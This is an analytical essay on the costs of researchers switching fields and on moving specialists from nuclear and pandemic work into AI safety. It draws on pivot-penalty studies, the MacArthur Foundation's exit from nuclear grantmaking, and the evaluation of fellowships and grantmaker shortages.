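The biologist can combine her switching cost with the value of each field. Let v(old) be the value of a fully productive year of her work in her present field, given how much others already do there, and let v(new) be the same for the other field. If she would keep a share *q* of her productivity after moving, she should move only if:

q × v(new) > v(old)

or, equivalently, if v(new)/v(old) is greater than 1/q.

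If we use the raw hit rates as a rough measure of productivity, *q* is 2.2/7.4, or about 30%, and a year in the new field must be worth more than 3.4 times as much. Other figures from Hill and colleagues give different thresholds.

| Comparison | Share of productivity kept | New field must be worth more than |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate, largest pivots against smallest | 30% | 3.4 times as much |
| The same, with unpublished preprints as misses | 19% | 5.2 times as much |
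| Average citations, largest pivots against smallest | 35% | 2.9 times as much |
| Hit rate after entering a new broad field | 60% | 1.7 times as much |

The last row is probably the closest to the biologist's choice. The first row compares a large move with the narrowest possible continuation of old work, and most researchers who stay in their field range more widely than that. When researchers enter a new field (one of 22 broad ones), their average pivot size rises from about 0.5 to about 0.7 and their chance of a hit falls by about 40%. Errors in assigning papers to fields could make that fall look smaller than it is. Someone who cares only about rare breakthroughs might need a threshold as high as seven, because small-pivot papers are three to seven times as likely as large-pivot papers to pass the highest citation cutoffs.

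None of these thresholds would rule out a move between problems that differ a hundredfold in value, as 80,000 Hours thinks some do. They matter much more when two problems are nearly tied, as AI and engineered pandemics are on 80,000 Hours' list, because the biologist would then do better to stay, even by the lowest threshold in the table.

The rule also depends on how long the loss lasts. Dashun Wang, one of the leaders of the pivot study, told Physics World, in *Thinking of switching research fields* (2025), that researchers who pivot are at a disadvantage "at least initially". Suppose the biologist works at 30% of her normal productivity for the first five years after moving, a period invented for this example, and at 100% from then on. If the deadline is five years away, the new field must be worth 3.3 times as much as her old one. If it is ten years away, she averages 65% and the threshold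 falls to about 1.5. At twenty years it is about 1.2. Hill and colleagues compare each paper with the previous three years of work, so someone who stays in her new field will soon be making small pivots again, but that doesn't guarantee her work will do as well as before.

### Why hit rates are only a rough guide

The ratio of 3.4 compares different people, so it is not a causal estimate. A researcher who moves may have run out of ideas or lost her funding. Comparing papers by the same person removes lasting differences in ability, but not the circumstances that made her move in a particular year. The evidence from retractions helps with that problem, but it covers people who moved because others' work had failed, and their loss may differ in size from that of someone a new employer has recruited.

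Citations also don't measure how much a risk has fallen. A report that persuades one government to monitor its sewage may protect millions of people but get few citations. A much-cited paper on making a virus more transmissible could increase the danger. Someone who moves into policy or operations may publish nothing, in which case a hit rate can't describe her work. The rule also ignores any harm to the field the biologist leaves, because it counts only her own output.

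She could estimate *q* better by spending, say, three months on a project in the new field. An experienced researcher there could then compare her work with that of other recruits, without knowing who wrote which. This comparison would reveal more about her expertise than about her reputation, although three months may be too short to show how fast she would improve.

### When moving should cost less

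People who change field early in their careers have more years to make up for the loss, as the arithmetic above shows. The data don't support the idea that they also lose less because they have less specialised knowledge. Hill and colleagues found the penalty among both younger and older researchers. In biomedicine, *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* reports that a one-standard-deviation increase in specialisation goes with about 25% more citations per paper, and that this reward is larger early in a career. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* likewise reports that the most productive scientists changed topic less than others in their first 12 years, and more than others later. That may be partly because young researchers leave topics where they are struggling.

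This evidence doesn't settle how hard it is to change field early in a career. The pivot study includes only researchers with at least five publications, which would exclude a biologist who has just finished her doctorate with three papers. An undergraduate choosing between biology and computer science has hardly entered a field yet.

Changing field should also be less of a setback if a researcher can keep using her methods. A virologist who already sequences viral genomes can use the same skills on wastewater, but she would have to replace most of them to work on AI policy. The evidence for this is indirect. Smaller pivots bring smaller penalties, and Wang advises researchers to anchor new work in their old field. But the journals a paper cites reflect both its topic and its methods, so the study can't show whether keeping a method reduces the penalty for someone whose topic has changed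 completely.

A newcomer might also avoid beginners' mistakes by joining people who know the field. COVID-19 papers had about 1.5 more authors than was normal for their fields, an increase of 28%, and their authors worked with new colleagues unusually often. Larger teams and teams with new co-authors tended to have more impact, but within both groups, papers with larger pivots still did worse than papers with smaller ones. A good team may improve a newcomer's work without removing the disadvantage of coming from a distant field. New co-authors aren't always insiders, so this only partly tests how much experienced colleagues can help.

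Changing field may hurt a researcher's impact less when the new field is young, because a newcomer has fewer established experts to catch up with. Research on COVID-19 offers some support. Among papers from 2020 on other subjects, larger pivots were associated with lower impact in 89.5% of fields, compared with only 59.5% among COVID-19 papers. But many fields had few COVID-19 papers, which makes their individual results unreliable, and the penalty still appeared in COVID-19 research as a whole. COVID-19 research was also not an entirely new field, since virologists had studied other coronaviruses for years.

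The evidence that newcomers avoid the usual penalty is weaker still for AI safety, which is also young but draws on an established science. The three largest fields without the penalty are small branches of computing, and its absence there may reflect how publications are recorded rather than how well newcomers do. Computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences, and databases treat each year's proceedings as a separate journal, so a researcher who publishes at the same conference every year can seem to have moved a long way. The larger computing fields do show the penalty, so a physicist entering AI safety may face it too, even though the field is young.

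## Objections to moving people from one risk to another

The break-even rule for changing fields leaves out the effects on the colleagues, job and field a person leaves. Most objections to encouraging such moves concern these effects, and people have debated them most fully in relation to the recent movement towards AI.

### How people moved towards AI

In early 2024 Todd held more than 25 individual meetings, mostly with senior managers and researchers who work on catastrophic risks. His summary, *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape* (2024), describes a big increase in the number of people working on AI safety. Some of the increase came from reallocation, as when the research organisation Rethink Priorities started an AI policy think tank, and the rest came from newcomers attracted by AI's new prominence. Todd gave no figures for either group, so we can't tell which was larger.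 His impression was that at least 60% of the effective altruism community's resources for catastrophic risk now went to AI safety or to problems that follow from AI. That seems to include many biosecurity specialists who stayed in their field but began working on dangers that involve both AI and biology.

In spring 2025, 80,000 Hours announced in *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* that it would put its proactive effort into helping people prepare for AGI. Its reasons were that companies might plausibly build AGI by 2030, that the risks were significant, and that few people were working on them. It kept its older advice online. According to one critic's post, *80 000 hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community*, about 80% of its new content would be about AGI, and it might stop promoting material on other causes.

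That June, 80,000 Hours added AI-enabled power grabs near the top of its ranking of problems and made nuclear weapons part of a broader entry on great power conflict, as it explained in *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems*. In 2026 its website listed nine AI-focused career paths first, then eight others, including pandemic prevention and nuclear weapons safety.

In February 2026, Qureshi gave the fullest argument for this emphasis on AI. Qureshi argued that earlier machines amplified human labour, but AI might replace it, including the work of invention, and so change society much faster than steam engines did. Qureshi added that readers who reject this argument can still worry about AI, because someone could use a less capable system to design a biological weapon.

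The critic who reported the 80% figure thought the change might be justified but disliked how little 80,000 Hours had consulted its readers. Another objected that 80,000 Hours existed to compare causes and was now treating that comparison as finished. Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours answered that organisations have always had to choose an intermediate goal on the way to doing good. Her colleague Jess Binksmith added that the career guide should be useful whichever problem a reader chooses, and that an explicit focus would make the organisation's views clearer.

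Koehler's answer is reasonable, but an organisation with an intermediate goal still has to keep checking whether that goal is the right one. 80,000 Hours calls its focus on AI a "significant bet" and acknowledges that AI might plateau, its risks might be lower than expected, or other problems might matter more.

### Can the field left behind still function?

A field needs enough people to train newcomers, check each other's work and respond to a crisis. Each departure may do little harm, but together they can leave too few people to do these things. Krepon recalls in *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet* that nobody had a plan for securing Soviet nuclear weapons as the country broke up, until specialists at Harvard, Stanford and the Brookings Institution devised one. Foundations had paid for much of their work. If those specialists had moved to another subject in the 1980s, reassembling them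 in time would have been very hard.

The closest thing to a test is the MacArthur Foundation's exit from nuclear grantmaking. The foundation's *Nuclear Challenges* puts its spending on nuclear security at $460 million over three decades, plus $100 million from 2015 to 2020. In 2015 the foundation set a goal of ending the production of weapons-usable material and eliminating the stockpiles by 2025. Its board later decided it no longer had a "line of sight" to that goal, according to the Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks*. At the end of 2020 the foundation decided to leave the field after about $30 million in final grants.

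Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, had "very high confidence" that a massive and perhaps irreversible brain drain would follow the loss of MacArthur's funding. MacArthur gave about $15 million of the roughly $47 million that nuclear security received from private donors each year. But Longview Philanthropy, a newer funder, expected to give around $10 million a year, so Toma put the remaining gap at only about $5 million.

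The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) draws on interviews with 68 people between December 2022 and July 2024. Of the ten core organisations that MacArthur supported to the end, nearly half had found some replacement money. Most grantees were anxious but hopeful, a couple were confident, and a couple thought their organisation or the field was in crisis. A few grantees had noticed that women and people of colour who had recently joined the field were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions.

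The effect of MacArthur's exit depended largely on how heavily an organisation had relied on its funding. The head of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* told reporters that the exit was already disruptive, while the head of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation expected to adjust, according to Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding Down*.

It isn't clear how far funding fell. According to the forum post *Here's the funding gap that gets me the most emotionally worked up*, it dropped from $50 million to $30 million a year, and people with decades of experience would be unable to find jobs. Writing in 2026, Gross still puts it at $40–50 million in *The Quiet Erosion of Nuclear Expertise in an Age of Competing Crises*, but expects it to fall further.

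Young people may have been affected most. *The Case for More Fun in the Nuke Field* (Manning, 2026) describes organisations that are hardly hiring and teams with only one or two people under 27. This is one young fellow's account, and he says there are dozens of reasons for the lack of newcomers, but it fits the evaluators' finding that recent arrivals left first. A field can keep its senior staff for years after it stops recruiting their successors, so its headcount may look healthy until they retire.

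Nobody seems to have counted nuclear specialists before and after MacArthur's exit, so Toma's prediction remains unconfirmed. People moving to AI may also do less harm than that exit, which removed funding for salaries. When a specialist leaves but her salary stays in the budget, her employer can hire someone else. But an adviser who steers a whole generation of graduates elsewhere could cut off a field's recruits even if its funding is secure.

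One could also object that private groups are a tiny part of nuclear policy. Toma puts US government spending at $63.4 billion a year, over a thousand times what private donors give. But most of that pays for the weapons and the people who run them, and Toma wants private money to support people who can question what governments do. Forty independent analysts may be close to the minimum needed for that, regardless of how many people work at weapons laboratories.

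Funders can prepare for such exits. Founders Pledge considers a major funder's departure one possible use for its Patient Philanthropy Fund, which invests money for later needs. A reserve could pay salaries for a few years while an organisation looks for new donors. But Toma warns against rescuing every organisation. She thought some should merge or close, and some grantees told the evaluators that the field might need a shake-up.

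### When everyone relies on the same forecast

If many people change careers because of one forecast, an error in that forecast can lead all of them to work on the wrong risk. Suppose 100 people choose between two risks, only one of which will need them soon, and each person has a forecast with a 70% chance of being right. If the forecasts are independent, about 70 people choose correctly, and the chance that fewer than half do is less than 1 in 10,000. If everyone uses the same forecast, there is a 30% chance that all 100 choose wrongly.

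Whether 70 of 100 people choose correctly or all 100 follow a shared forecast with a 70% chance of being right, the average number who choose correctly is 70. But the results differ if returns diminish. If progress grows with the square root of the number of well-placed people, 70 people achieve about 8.4 units, while a 70% chance of having 100 and a 30% chance of having none yields an average of only 7. Keeping 16 of the 100 people on the less likely risk would raise that average to about 7.6, even if everyone still believed the shared forecast.

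Defenders of moving people to AI can reply that a wrong date wouldn't waste all their work. If misplaced people still achieve 40% of what well-placed ones would, independent forecasts give 9.1 units and a shared forecast gives 8.9, so most of the difference disappears. This reply works better for mistakes about when AI will become dangerous than about whether it will, because work on AI won't help at all if the real danger is a pathogen.

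Shared funding makes errors more likely to spread. Todd wrote in 2024 that after FTX collapsed, the community's funding for catastrophic risks had become heavily concentrated in Open Philanthropy, which he called a single point of failure. He reasoned that if the community had $20 billion to allocate, a second large funder whose ideas improved later decisions by 10% would add $2 billion of value. A reader pointed out that the new funder would pay for some projects Open Philanthropy would have supported anyway, and Todd agreed this would reduce the benefit.

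People share estimates of nuclear risk as well as of when AI will arrive. In the same discussion, Ord said he had assumed that nuclear war threatens humanity's future about as much through the collapse of civilisation as through direct extinction. Another reader calculated that this implied a yearly chance of direct extinction of about 5 in a million, some 840,000 times the reader's own figure. People who leave nuclear policy because a respected author ranks it below AI are relying on an estimate that another careful person may consider far too high or far too low.

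untanglerfish, a forum user, proposed a way to limit how long such an error could last. 80,000 Hours would promise publicly to return to a broader focus if AI investment fell below a stated amount, or if models failed to reach a stated benchmark by 2030. That would be a useful check on an organisation whose staff and reputation depend increasingly on one cause. But it would come too late for someone who had given up virology in 2025, and models could pass the benchmark without becoming dangerous.

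Other readers feared that 80,000 Hours would lose credibility for years if AI progress stalled. Its staff answered that keeping a broad focus also had drawbacks, because it would misrepresent their beliefs and miss people interested mainly in AI. Honesty is a strong reason for an organisation to publish its conclusions, but it doesn't give every other adviser and funder a reason to adopt them.

### What a specialist takes with her

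An experienced person may be much harder to replace than her job title suggests. Gross gives the example of the inspectors, analysts and diplomats who learned to verify nuclear treaties by doing it. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026, so their successors now have no such treaty to train on. If an inspector moves to AI policy, her employer may find no replacement who has carried out an inspection.

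Employers in the wider nuclear field are already struggling to replace older workers. The Stimson Center's *Securing the Future* (2026) reports that government and private employers in the United States are losing significant numbers of retirement-age specialists. Most of this workforce maintains weapons and power plants, so the report offers little direct evidence about arms control. But the shortage leaves arms control groups with fewer experienced people to hire.

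To judge a move, we compare what the old field loses with what the new one gains. Suppose an inspector does 10 units of good a year, and her replacement starts at 2 and improves steadily to 10 over ten years. The old field loses 40 units over that decade, or 100 if nobody replaces her. In AI policy she would do 7 units a year, but the runner-up for her new post would have done 5, so the new field gains only 20 units over the same period.

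A unit of AI work has to be worth more than twice as much as a unit of inspection work to justify the move, if we ignore what the replacement and the runner-up would otherwise have done. If nobody replaces her, it has to be worth five times as much. But if the AI post would otherwise stay empty, the move gains 70 units and is worthwhile even if both kinds of work are equally valuable. A specialist should therefore find out who else wants the new post as well as who could take over the old one.

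Contacts can matter as much as knowledge. Emma Belcher led MacArthur's nuclear programme for nearly a decade before she left in 2020 to run the Ploughshares Fund, which also makes nuclear grants. MacArthur decided to end the programme the same year. By one account, a new president had arrived and nobody inside the foundation was left to argue for nuclear work. We can't know whether Belcher could have saved the programme, and she stayed in the field. But her case suggests that a field can suffer when one person leaves an influential post, even if the number of people working on the problem stays the same.

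The reply is that people who move don't forget what they know. The inspector could advise her old colleagues for a few days a month, or apply her knowledge to verifying agreements about AI. Gross also recommends links between nuclear specialists and AI safety researchers, because armed forces are debating whether to use AI to warn of an attack, and its use could leave leaders less time to decide. Someone who works on that question keeps most of her expertise and can return to nuclear policy if needed. This answers the objection for moves to neighbouring problems, but it doesn't help much if the inspector becomes a recruiter for an AI laboratory and stops following her old subject.

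### Harm that people suffer now

Critics also object that concern for distant catastrophes takes effort away from people who are suffering today. A malaria researcher who moves to AI safety leaves patients who would certainly have benefited, to lower a probability that nobody can measure. Critics also worry that warnings about extinction from AI make the public and politicians overlook biased or harmful AI systems that companies already use.

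Hoes and Gilardi tested the claim about public attention in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. In every case, participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

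These experiments measured public concern, not career choices. People can worry about two dangers at once, but a researcher can't work full-time on both. The experiments also can't show how years of news coverage affect people, or how a minister with time for one bill chooses between two. They are good evidence that hearing about extinction doesn't make the public indifferent to present harms, but they provide no evidence on whether AI safety takes researchers away from malaria.

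People usually defend such a move by arguing that it does more good in expectation, even for people alive today. In the invented examples used earlier, an extra year of work on a disease saved 20 lives, while a year on an extinction risk saved about 870 in expectation. The second figure would have to be more than 44 times too high for the disease work to save more lives. But an error that large is quite possible for a risk that nobody has observed, whereas researchers can test the effect of a malaria drug. A reader who distrusts such estimates, or who thinks we owe more to identifiable patients than to statistical ones, can reasonably reject the move.

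Advocates for nuclear safety could make the opposite complaint, with equal reason, that present problems have drawn money away from preventing a catastrophe. MacArthur left nuclear risk while concern about nuclear war was rising. When it published *Increasing Our Charitable Giving Through 2028* (2026), its website listed four Big Bets, its name for large, time-limited programmes: AI opportunity, climate, criminal justice and local news. Most of these address harm that people already suffer.

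### Teaching people not to specialise

Anyone who sees advisers change their priorities every few years may conclude that specialising is foolish. Expecting to be moved to another risk has the same effect as the deadline in the earlier training example, where four years of training was worthwhile only if the biologist could stay in her field for more than eight years. If many people expect to be moved before then, each may sensibly decide not to train, and nobody will become an expert in treaty verification or high-containment laboratories.

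Advisers and funders give them some grounds for this expectation. 80,000 Hours says it expects its list to keep changing rapidly and its own views to change, "possibly quite a lot". MacArthur was winding down 13 areas of work by 2019 to make room for the Big Bets, and then ended the nuclear Big Bet early. Daryl Kimball, who runs the Arms Control Association, told Inside Philanthropy that it can be unrealistic to expect fundamental change on such problems within five or ten years. A young analyst who hears this may wonder whether anyone will still fund her work after ten years.

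There seems to be no direct evidence that such changes make people less willing to specialise. Researchers could look for it by asking students how long they expect their chosen problem to remain a priority, then checking which of them begin long training.

Never moving people can waste much of their work when a problem becomes far less important. Suppose a problem becomes a quarter as important as it was and a specialist has 15 working years left. If she stays, her remaining work is worth 3.75 years at the problem's original importance. If she moves to a problem as important as hers used to be and loses three years to retraining, it is worth 12 years. But if her problem has become only 10% less important, staying is worth 13.5 years, so she should stay.

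Institutions have the same difficulty. John Palfrey, MacArthur's president, argues that a foundation that never ends a programme can't change with the times. Toma describes funders who, because of ego, inertia or friendships, keep favourite organisations on "philanthropic life-support", with enough money to survive but too little to achieve much. Never redirecting anyone would make such cases common.

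Advisers can avoid most of the harm by asking specialists to move only when priorities have changed a great deal. When priorities change less, advisers can steer people who haven't yet specialised. Specialists can also adapt without leaving their field. According to Gross, arms control scholars kept their funding after the Cold War by applying their expertise to the spread of nuclear weapons to new states and terrorists, which worried governments at the time.

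### Recruiting newcomers instead

Most of these problems arise because an existing specialist leaves her work. A student who goes straight into AI safety doesn't leave an inspection team short of staff or waste a decade of training. Newcomers may also bring ideas that people already in the community lack. If a field can grow this way, recruiting newcomers seems better than persuading a virologist to change careers.

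Newcomers need experienced people to teach them. In 2024 Todd thought that so many junior people had become interested in AI safety that the main shortage was probably of mentors and managers. Suppose a field has 100 experienced managers who can each supervise three newcomers. Once 300 newcomers have arrived, recruiting another student adds little, but persuading an experienced manager to move from biosecurity makes room for three more. The argument for recruiting newcomers instead of moving people is therefore weakest in young, fast-growing fields, where experienced people are scarce. The shortage in AI safety may have eased since, because Todd also noticed former leaders returning to research, which one reader took as a sign that others could now do the managing.

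Recruiting newcomers to one field can also take people from others. If 30 of every 100 students who enter AI safety would otherwise have gone into biosecurity or nuclear policy, those fields lose 30 future specialists, even though no current employee has left. Todd reported that talking directly about AI safety attracted more people than talking about effective altruism, and that some groups had changed how they recruit. Students who join through an AI course may be less likely to hear about pandemics before choosing a field than those who join through a general course on doing good.

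Recruiting newcomers doesn't protect against an error in a shared forecast either. If every new student prepares for AGI in 2030 and the forecast is wrong, they will all have made the same mistake, just as experienced people would have. If the forecast is right, many of them will still be learning when their work is needed most.

### Questions to ask before encouraging a move

Suppose a funder wants to pay a treaty inspector to move into AI policy. It could start by asking:

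- How many others can do her present job, and does her employer have the money and the applicants to replace her?
- How long would a replacement need to become as useful as she is, and would she help to train them?
- Who would take the AI post if she declined, and how much less would they achieve?
- Which forecast does the case for moving depend on, and did the last ten people who moved rely on the same one?
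- Could she do something just as valuable for AI from inside nuclear policy, for example on early-warning systems?
- Could a newcomer do the job, and if so, who would supervise them?
- What would she do if the forecast proved wrong, and would her old field still have a place for her?

The funder can't answer all of these questions alone. The inspector's current employer will know most about the first two, but it has an interest in exaggerating how hard she is to replace, so the funder should also ask someone who has recently tried to hire an inspector.

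## Fellowships, grants and recruitment as ways of moving people

A funder that wants to move people into work on a risk can train them, pay for a career change, invite proposals, search for candidates or help someone start an organisation. These methods reach different people, and money spent on the wrong one may only change who holds which job. The most detailed records come from AI safety.

### Five ways to move people

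A training fellowship gives people a mentor and an income for a few months. MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* describes a 12-week programme in Berkeley and London. Each fellow receives $1,250 a week, another $2,000 a week for computing, help with housing, and a research manager who helps plan the project and keep it moving. The stipend and computing alone total $39,000 per fellow. Since late 2021, 631 people have taken part.

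Fellowships mostly reach people who already want to enter the field, and those that are easier to get into lead to the more selective ones. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* puts the chance of getting into SPAR, a part-time, unpaid online programme, at about 20% in autumn 2025, and the chance of getting into MATS at about 5% in summer 2026.

A career-change grant pays one person to retrain or try a project without joining a programme. It suits someone who can't move to Berkeley for three months, but it doesn't provide colleagues or a supervisor. One former MATS fellow had applied for AI safety jobs for years and found short-term grants too stressful. A grant's effect may also fade, as it did after four to five years in Myers's study of targeted research grants.

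In a call for proposals, the funder describes the work it wants and waits for applicants. The call can reach people the funder has never heard of, but the funder's staff have to read every application.

Headhunters start from a vacancy and look for someone to fill it. De Santis (2026) explains how 80,000 Hours does this. An employer describes the role, an AI system searches a database of more than 16,000 candidates, and a person refines the list. In one quarter of 2026 the team ran 187 searches for 79 organisations, and it has helped place more than 40 people since 2025. Headhunters can approach people who aren't looking for a new job, such as our treaty inspector, but only if they know about them. About half of the people employers eventually hired for these roles were never in the database.

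Seed money pays for a new organisation, which can then create jobs for others. Coefficient Giving's first grant to what became MATS was $250,000 in 2019, when students were running it as a side project. MATS says around 10% of its alumni have since co-founded organisations. In its 2024 alumni survey, one respondent wrote that Apollo Research, a technical AI safety organisation, would not exist without MATS. The founder of Timaeus, another such organisation, thought something like its research agenda would probably have appeared without MATS, but more than a year later.

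### Who is in short supply

In a May 2026 review of hiring in AI safety, a field-builder (someone who recruits, trains and connects people in a field) estimated that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows would finish research programmes that year. That was about twice the number of full-time equivalents counted across the whole field in 2025. Many of the programmes accepted fewer than 3% of applicants. Yet organisations were short of research managers, senior operations staff, senior researchers who could act as mentors, and grantmakers (who investigate possible grants and recommend which to fund).

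The reviewer had been in AI safety for only four months and acknowledged relying heavily on a few sources, mainly MATS and Coefficient Giving grantmakers. Some of the figures are much weaker than others. The acceptance rates come from the reviewer's own unpublished research but roughly match what fellowships report. Pivotal, which runs a research fellowship, typically accepts around 3% of applicants and estimates that similar programmes accept 1% to 5%. The reviewer gave no published source for the estimate of 2,000 to 2,500 fellows.

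The evidence on mentors comes largely from MATS, which interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. It concluded that organisations had too few senior researchers to supervise juniors, so they hired very selectively, and that AI was making this worse by raising the standard human researchers had to meet. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) reports that research manager posts are hard to fill partly because people who care about AI safety usually want to do research themselves. It bases this mainly on one leader's account, though it says others agree.

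For senior operations staff, the review relied partly on five unpublished interviews. In March 2026, a former Coefficient Giving grantmaker estimated that there were 30 to 60 grantmakers worldwide. He spent 20 minutes on the estimate and had low confidence in it. Including programme leaders, advisers and people in similar roles would raise it to 70 to 90. For leaders and founders, the reviewer found only anecdotes.

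The field may also be failing to use people it could already hire. *A Complete Overview of Our AI Safety Talent Pipelines* attributes this to a job market that doesn't match skilled people to roles. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes 13 professionals with an average of 15 years' experience, who called entering AI safety the most complicated career change they had made. If poor matching is the main problem, headhunting will help more than another fellowship. But poor matching can coexist with a real shortage, since an employer can receive hundreds of applications and find nobody who knows both the field and the job.

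### Why more entrants may add little

A shortage of supervisors is one limit on how many newcomers a field can absorb. A new fellow also needs an organisation with enough managers to take on more staff, and a funder who has approved her salary. Suppose 200 fellows finish their training in a year, but supervisors have time for 120, organisations can manage 90, and grantmakers can approve funding for 60 posts. Only 60 fellows will start work, even if another 100 are trained.

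One more grantmaker, able to approve 20 more posts, would raise the number to 80. A second would raise it only to 90, because organisations couldn't manage more people. A third would add nothing until organisations hired more managers. A funder therefore has to keep checking which shortage matters most.

Extra applicants can still help if employers use the larger pool to pick better people, but this is hard. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) cites a senior researcher's later assessment of 60 junior AI safety researchers. Their average rating hardly changed, but individual ratings moved a lot, with a standard deviation of 1.37 on a ten-point scale. One of the two strongest performers had first been rated "below average". Today's fellows may also become supervisors, if the deadline leaves them enough time.

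MATS has found many more mentors. It had 20 mentors for 63 fellows in the winter of 2023–24, and by summer 2026 it was placing about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort. But these mentors volunteer for a few months, while an employer has to supervise a junior researcher for years, so the shortage inside organisations may be as bad as before.

### The case for more grantmakers

Coefficient Giving made the strongest case for hiring grantmakers in its post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026). It expected a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million, and said that if it hired one fewer, that money would usually sit in an account for another year. It had already closed a call for proposals so that its staff could spend more time identifying gaps and finding founders to fill them, which takes more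 work per dollar than reading applications. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* also warns that much of the new money might take years to spend, though Coefficient Giving is 80,000 Hours' main funder.

Coefficient Giving expected to give about $1 billion of its main donor's money to AI work in 2026. Divided among 30 to 60 grantmakers, that is $17–33 million each. But this average doesn't show how much one more grantmaker would add. Renewing a $10 million grant to a familiar organisation may take less time than investigating a $200,000 grant to an unfamiliar one, and a new grantmaker may work mostly on grants to unfamiliar applicants.

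The blogger Scott Alexander raised two objections. The first was that appeals like this one lead thousands of capable people to apply, only for the organisation to reject them all. The second was that he couldn't see why Coefficient Giving found it so hard to direct money well. He named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund hires people, sometimes including him, for a month or two to direct millions of dollars to groups like these, and if the temporary hires do this well, he thought Coefficient Giving should be able to as well.

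Coefficient Giving replied that it often hired generalist grantmakers straight from university, but could take on only so many before it needed more managers. Another reader noted that the four examples it gave had all gone to Harvard or Oxford. Some of the unfunded organisations were waiting for a grantmaker to investigate them. Others wanted money from different donors, or could put more money to good use but not good enough to meet Coefficient Giving's standard. More grantmakers would help the first group much more than the others, so an unfunded project is only weak evidence that grantmakers are scarce.

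Funders could also investigate small grants less thoroughly. *We're building grantmaking.ai* announces a $1 million round of quick grants worth $5,000 to $50,000 each, enough for 20 to 200 grants. A grant of this size could pay the biologist to try a new field for three months, but it couldn't fund a new institute.

### Does the pipeline favour researchers?

In *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised for researchers*, Clay (2025) argues that programmes train people for the wrong jobs. He counted more than 20 full-time AI safety fellowships and knew of only three for people who didn't want to be researchers, none of which accepted more than 2% of applicants. Yet the 25 effective altruism leaders in one survey thought the skills most worth recruiting for were leadership, policy expertise and media engagement.

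Clay thinks this imbalance also affects who ends up in other roles. Someone slightly too weak at research to win a fellowship might be outstanding in government but conclude that the field has no place for her. Fellows gain contacts and proof of commitment, which later help them get management jobs. He expects that an employer hiring a manager would see a former MATS fellow who became a research manager as more committed to the cause than an experienced manager from a technology company, although a research fellowship is little evidence of management ability.

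A reader who had done a lot of hiring would also pick the former fellow, but for a different reason. The reader had taught researchers to manage people adequately, but couldn't teach a manager enough about the technology to set priorities well. A former civil servant agreed, having taught mathematics to non-technical staff who all dropped out. However, 80,000 Hours says project managers and executive coaches can make excellent research managers if they have some familiarity with the field. The two sides may be describing different jobs, since a manager who keeps ten projects on schedule may not need to understand the experiments as well as one who decides which to run.

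The staff an organisation needs also depend on its size. *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* (2024) found in 31 interviews that organisations with fewer than 10 staff mainly wanted people who could run experiments, while those with 10 to 30 also gave priority to managers and communicators. Clay spent only about 30 hours on his research and called his confidence medium, but programmes have since begun to change in the direction he wanted. In autumn 2026, MATS added a track for founders and field-builders.

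### What a placement rate leaves out

When MATS advertised its summer 2026 programme, it said that about 80% of its alumni worked in AI safety or security. By September the figure on its website was 75%, perhaps because some recent fellows hadn't found jobs yet. Neither figure shows how many alumni would have entered the field anyway.

Even the share of alumni who work in the field can be uncertain. In 2024, 72 alumni of the first four MATS programmes answered its survey, a response rate of 46%. Of these, 49% had jobs or internships in AI safety and 29% did independent research, or 78% in total. The share among all alumni could be anywhere from about 36%, if no non-respondents were in the field, to about 90%, if all of them were.

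In the same survey, 30% said they would have come without a stipend. Thomas-Walters suggests that people this motivated would probably have entered the field without MATS. That may be right, but they might also have come unpaid because they badly needed the mentoring. In a later survey with 123 respondents, MATS asked what had helped them. Greater skill got 32 mentions, a stronger résumé 30, professional contacts 24 and a mentor's reference 21. New skills add to what the field can do, whereas a stronger résumé may only help a fellow beat another good candidate.

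The effect of an introductory AI safety course appears to have depended on whether participants already hoped to enter the field. Its organisers found that 123 of 342 alumni worked roughly full-time on AI safety, compared with 18 when they applied. Of the 105 who had joined since, 85 had already hoped to enter the field and 20 had expressed no interest. The organisers believed that most of the 20 would not have entered without the course, but claimed only that it had helped the other 85 find good roles sooner and do better work.

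### A worked example

Suppose 100 people complete a $6 million fellowship, and 80 of them enter the field. If 50 would have entered anyway, the fellowship has added 30 people, who together do 150 person-years of work over five years.

The fellowship also brings the other 50 into the field six months early, which adds 25 years. The 100 mentors each gave up one day a week for 12 weeks, or about 4.6 years together. If a mentor's year is worth five of a junior researcher's, that subtracts 23 years. Without the fellowship, the 30 new people would have done other useful work. If that work was worth a fifth as much, it subtracts another 30 years, leaving 122.

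Suppose 20 of the 30 took posts that equally good people would otherwise have filled, and the people they displaced did the other work instead. The fellowship then adds only 10 people to the field, and the total falls to 42 years.

| What the funder counts | Years of work added | Cost per year of work |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who entered the field | 400 | $15,000 |
| Only the 30 who would not have entered | 150 | $40,000 |
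| The same, with earlier entry, mentors' time and other work included | 122 | $49,000 |
| The same, if others would have filled 20 of the posts | 42 | $143,000 |

With the same 80% placement rate, a fellowship could cost $15,000 or $143,000 per year of work. All these inputs are invented, but a funder could estimate the two that matter most, which are how many fellows would have entered the field anyway and how many posts others would have filled.

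### Finding out who would have entered anyway

A programme could compare its fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place. Thomas-Walters audited 17 AI safety talent programmes and found that none had published such a comparison or used any other control group. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims, and only one gave the full cost per outcome. BlueDot Impact, which has raised $35 million, said that 25% of its graduates landed "impactful roles" within six months, but did not define the term.

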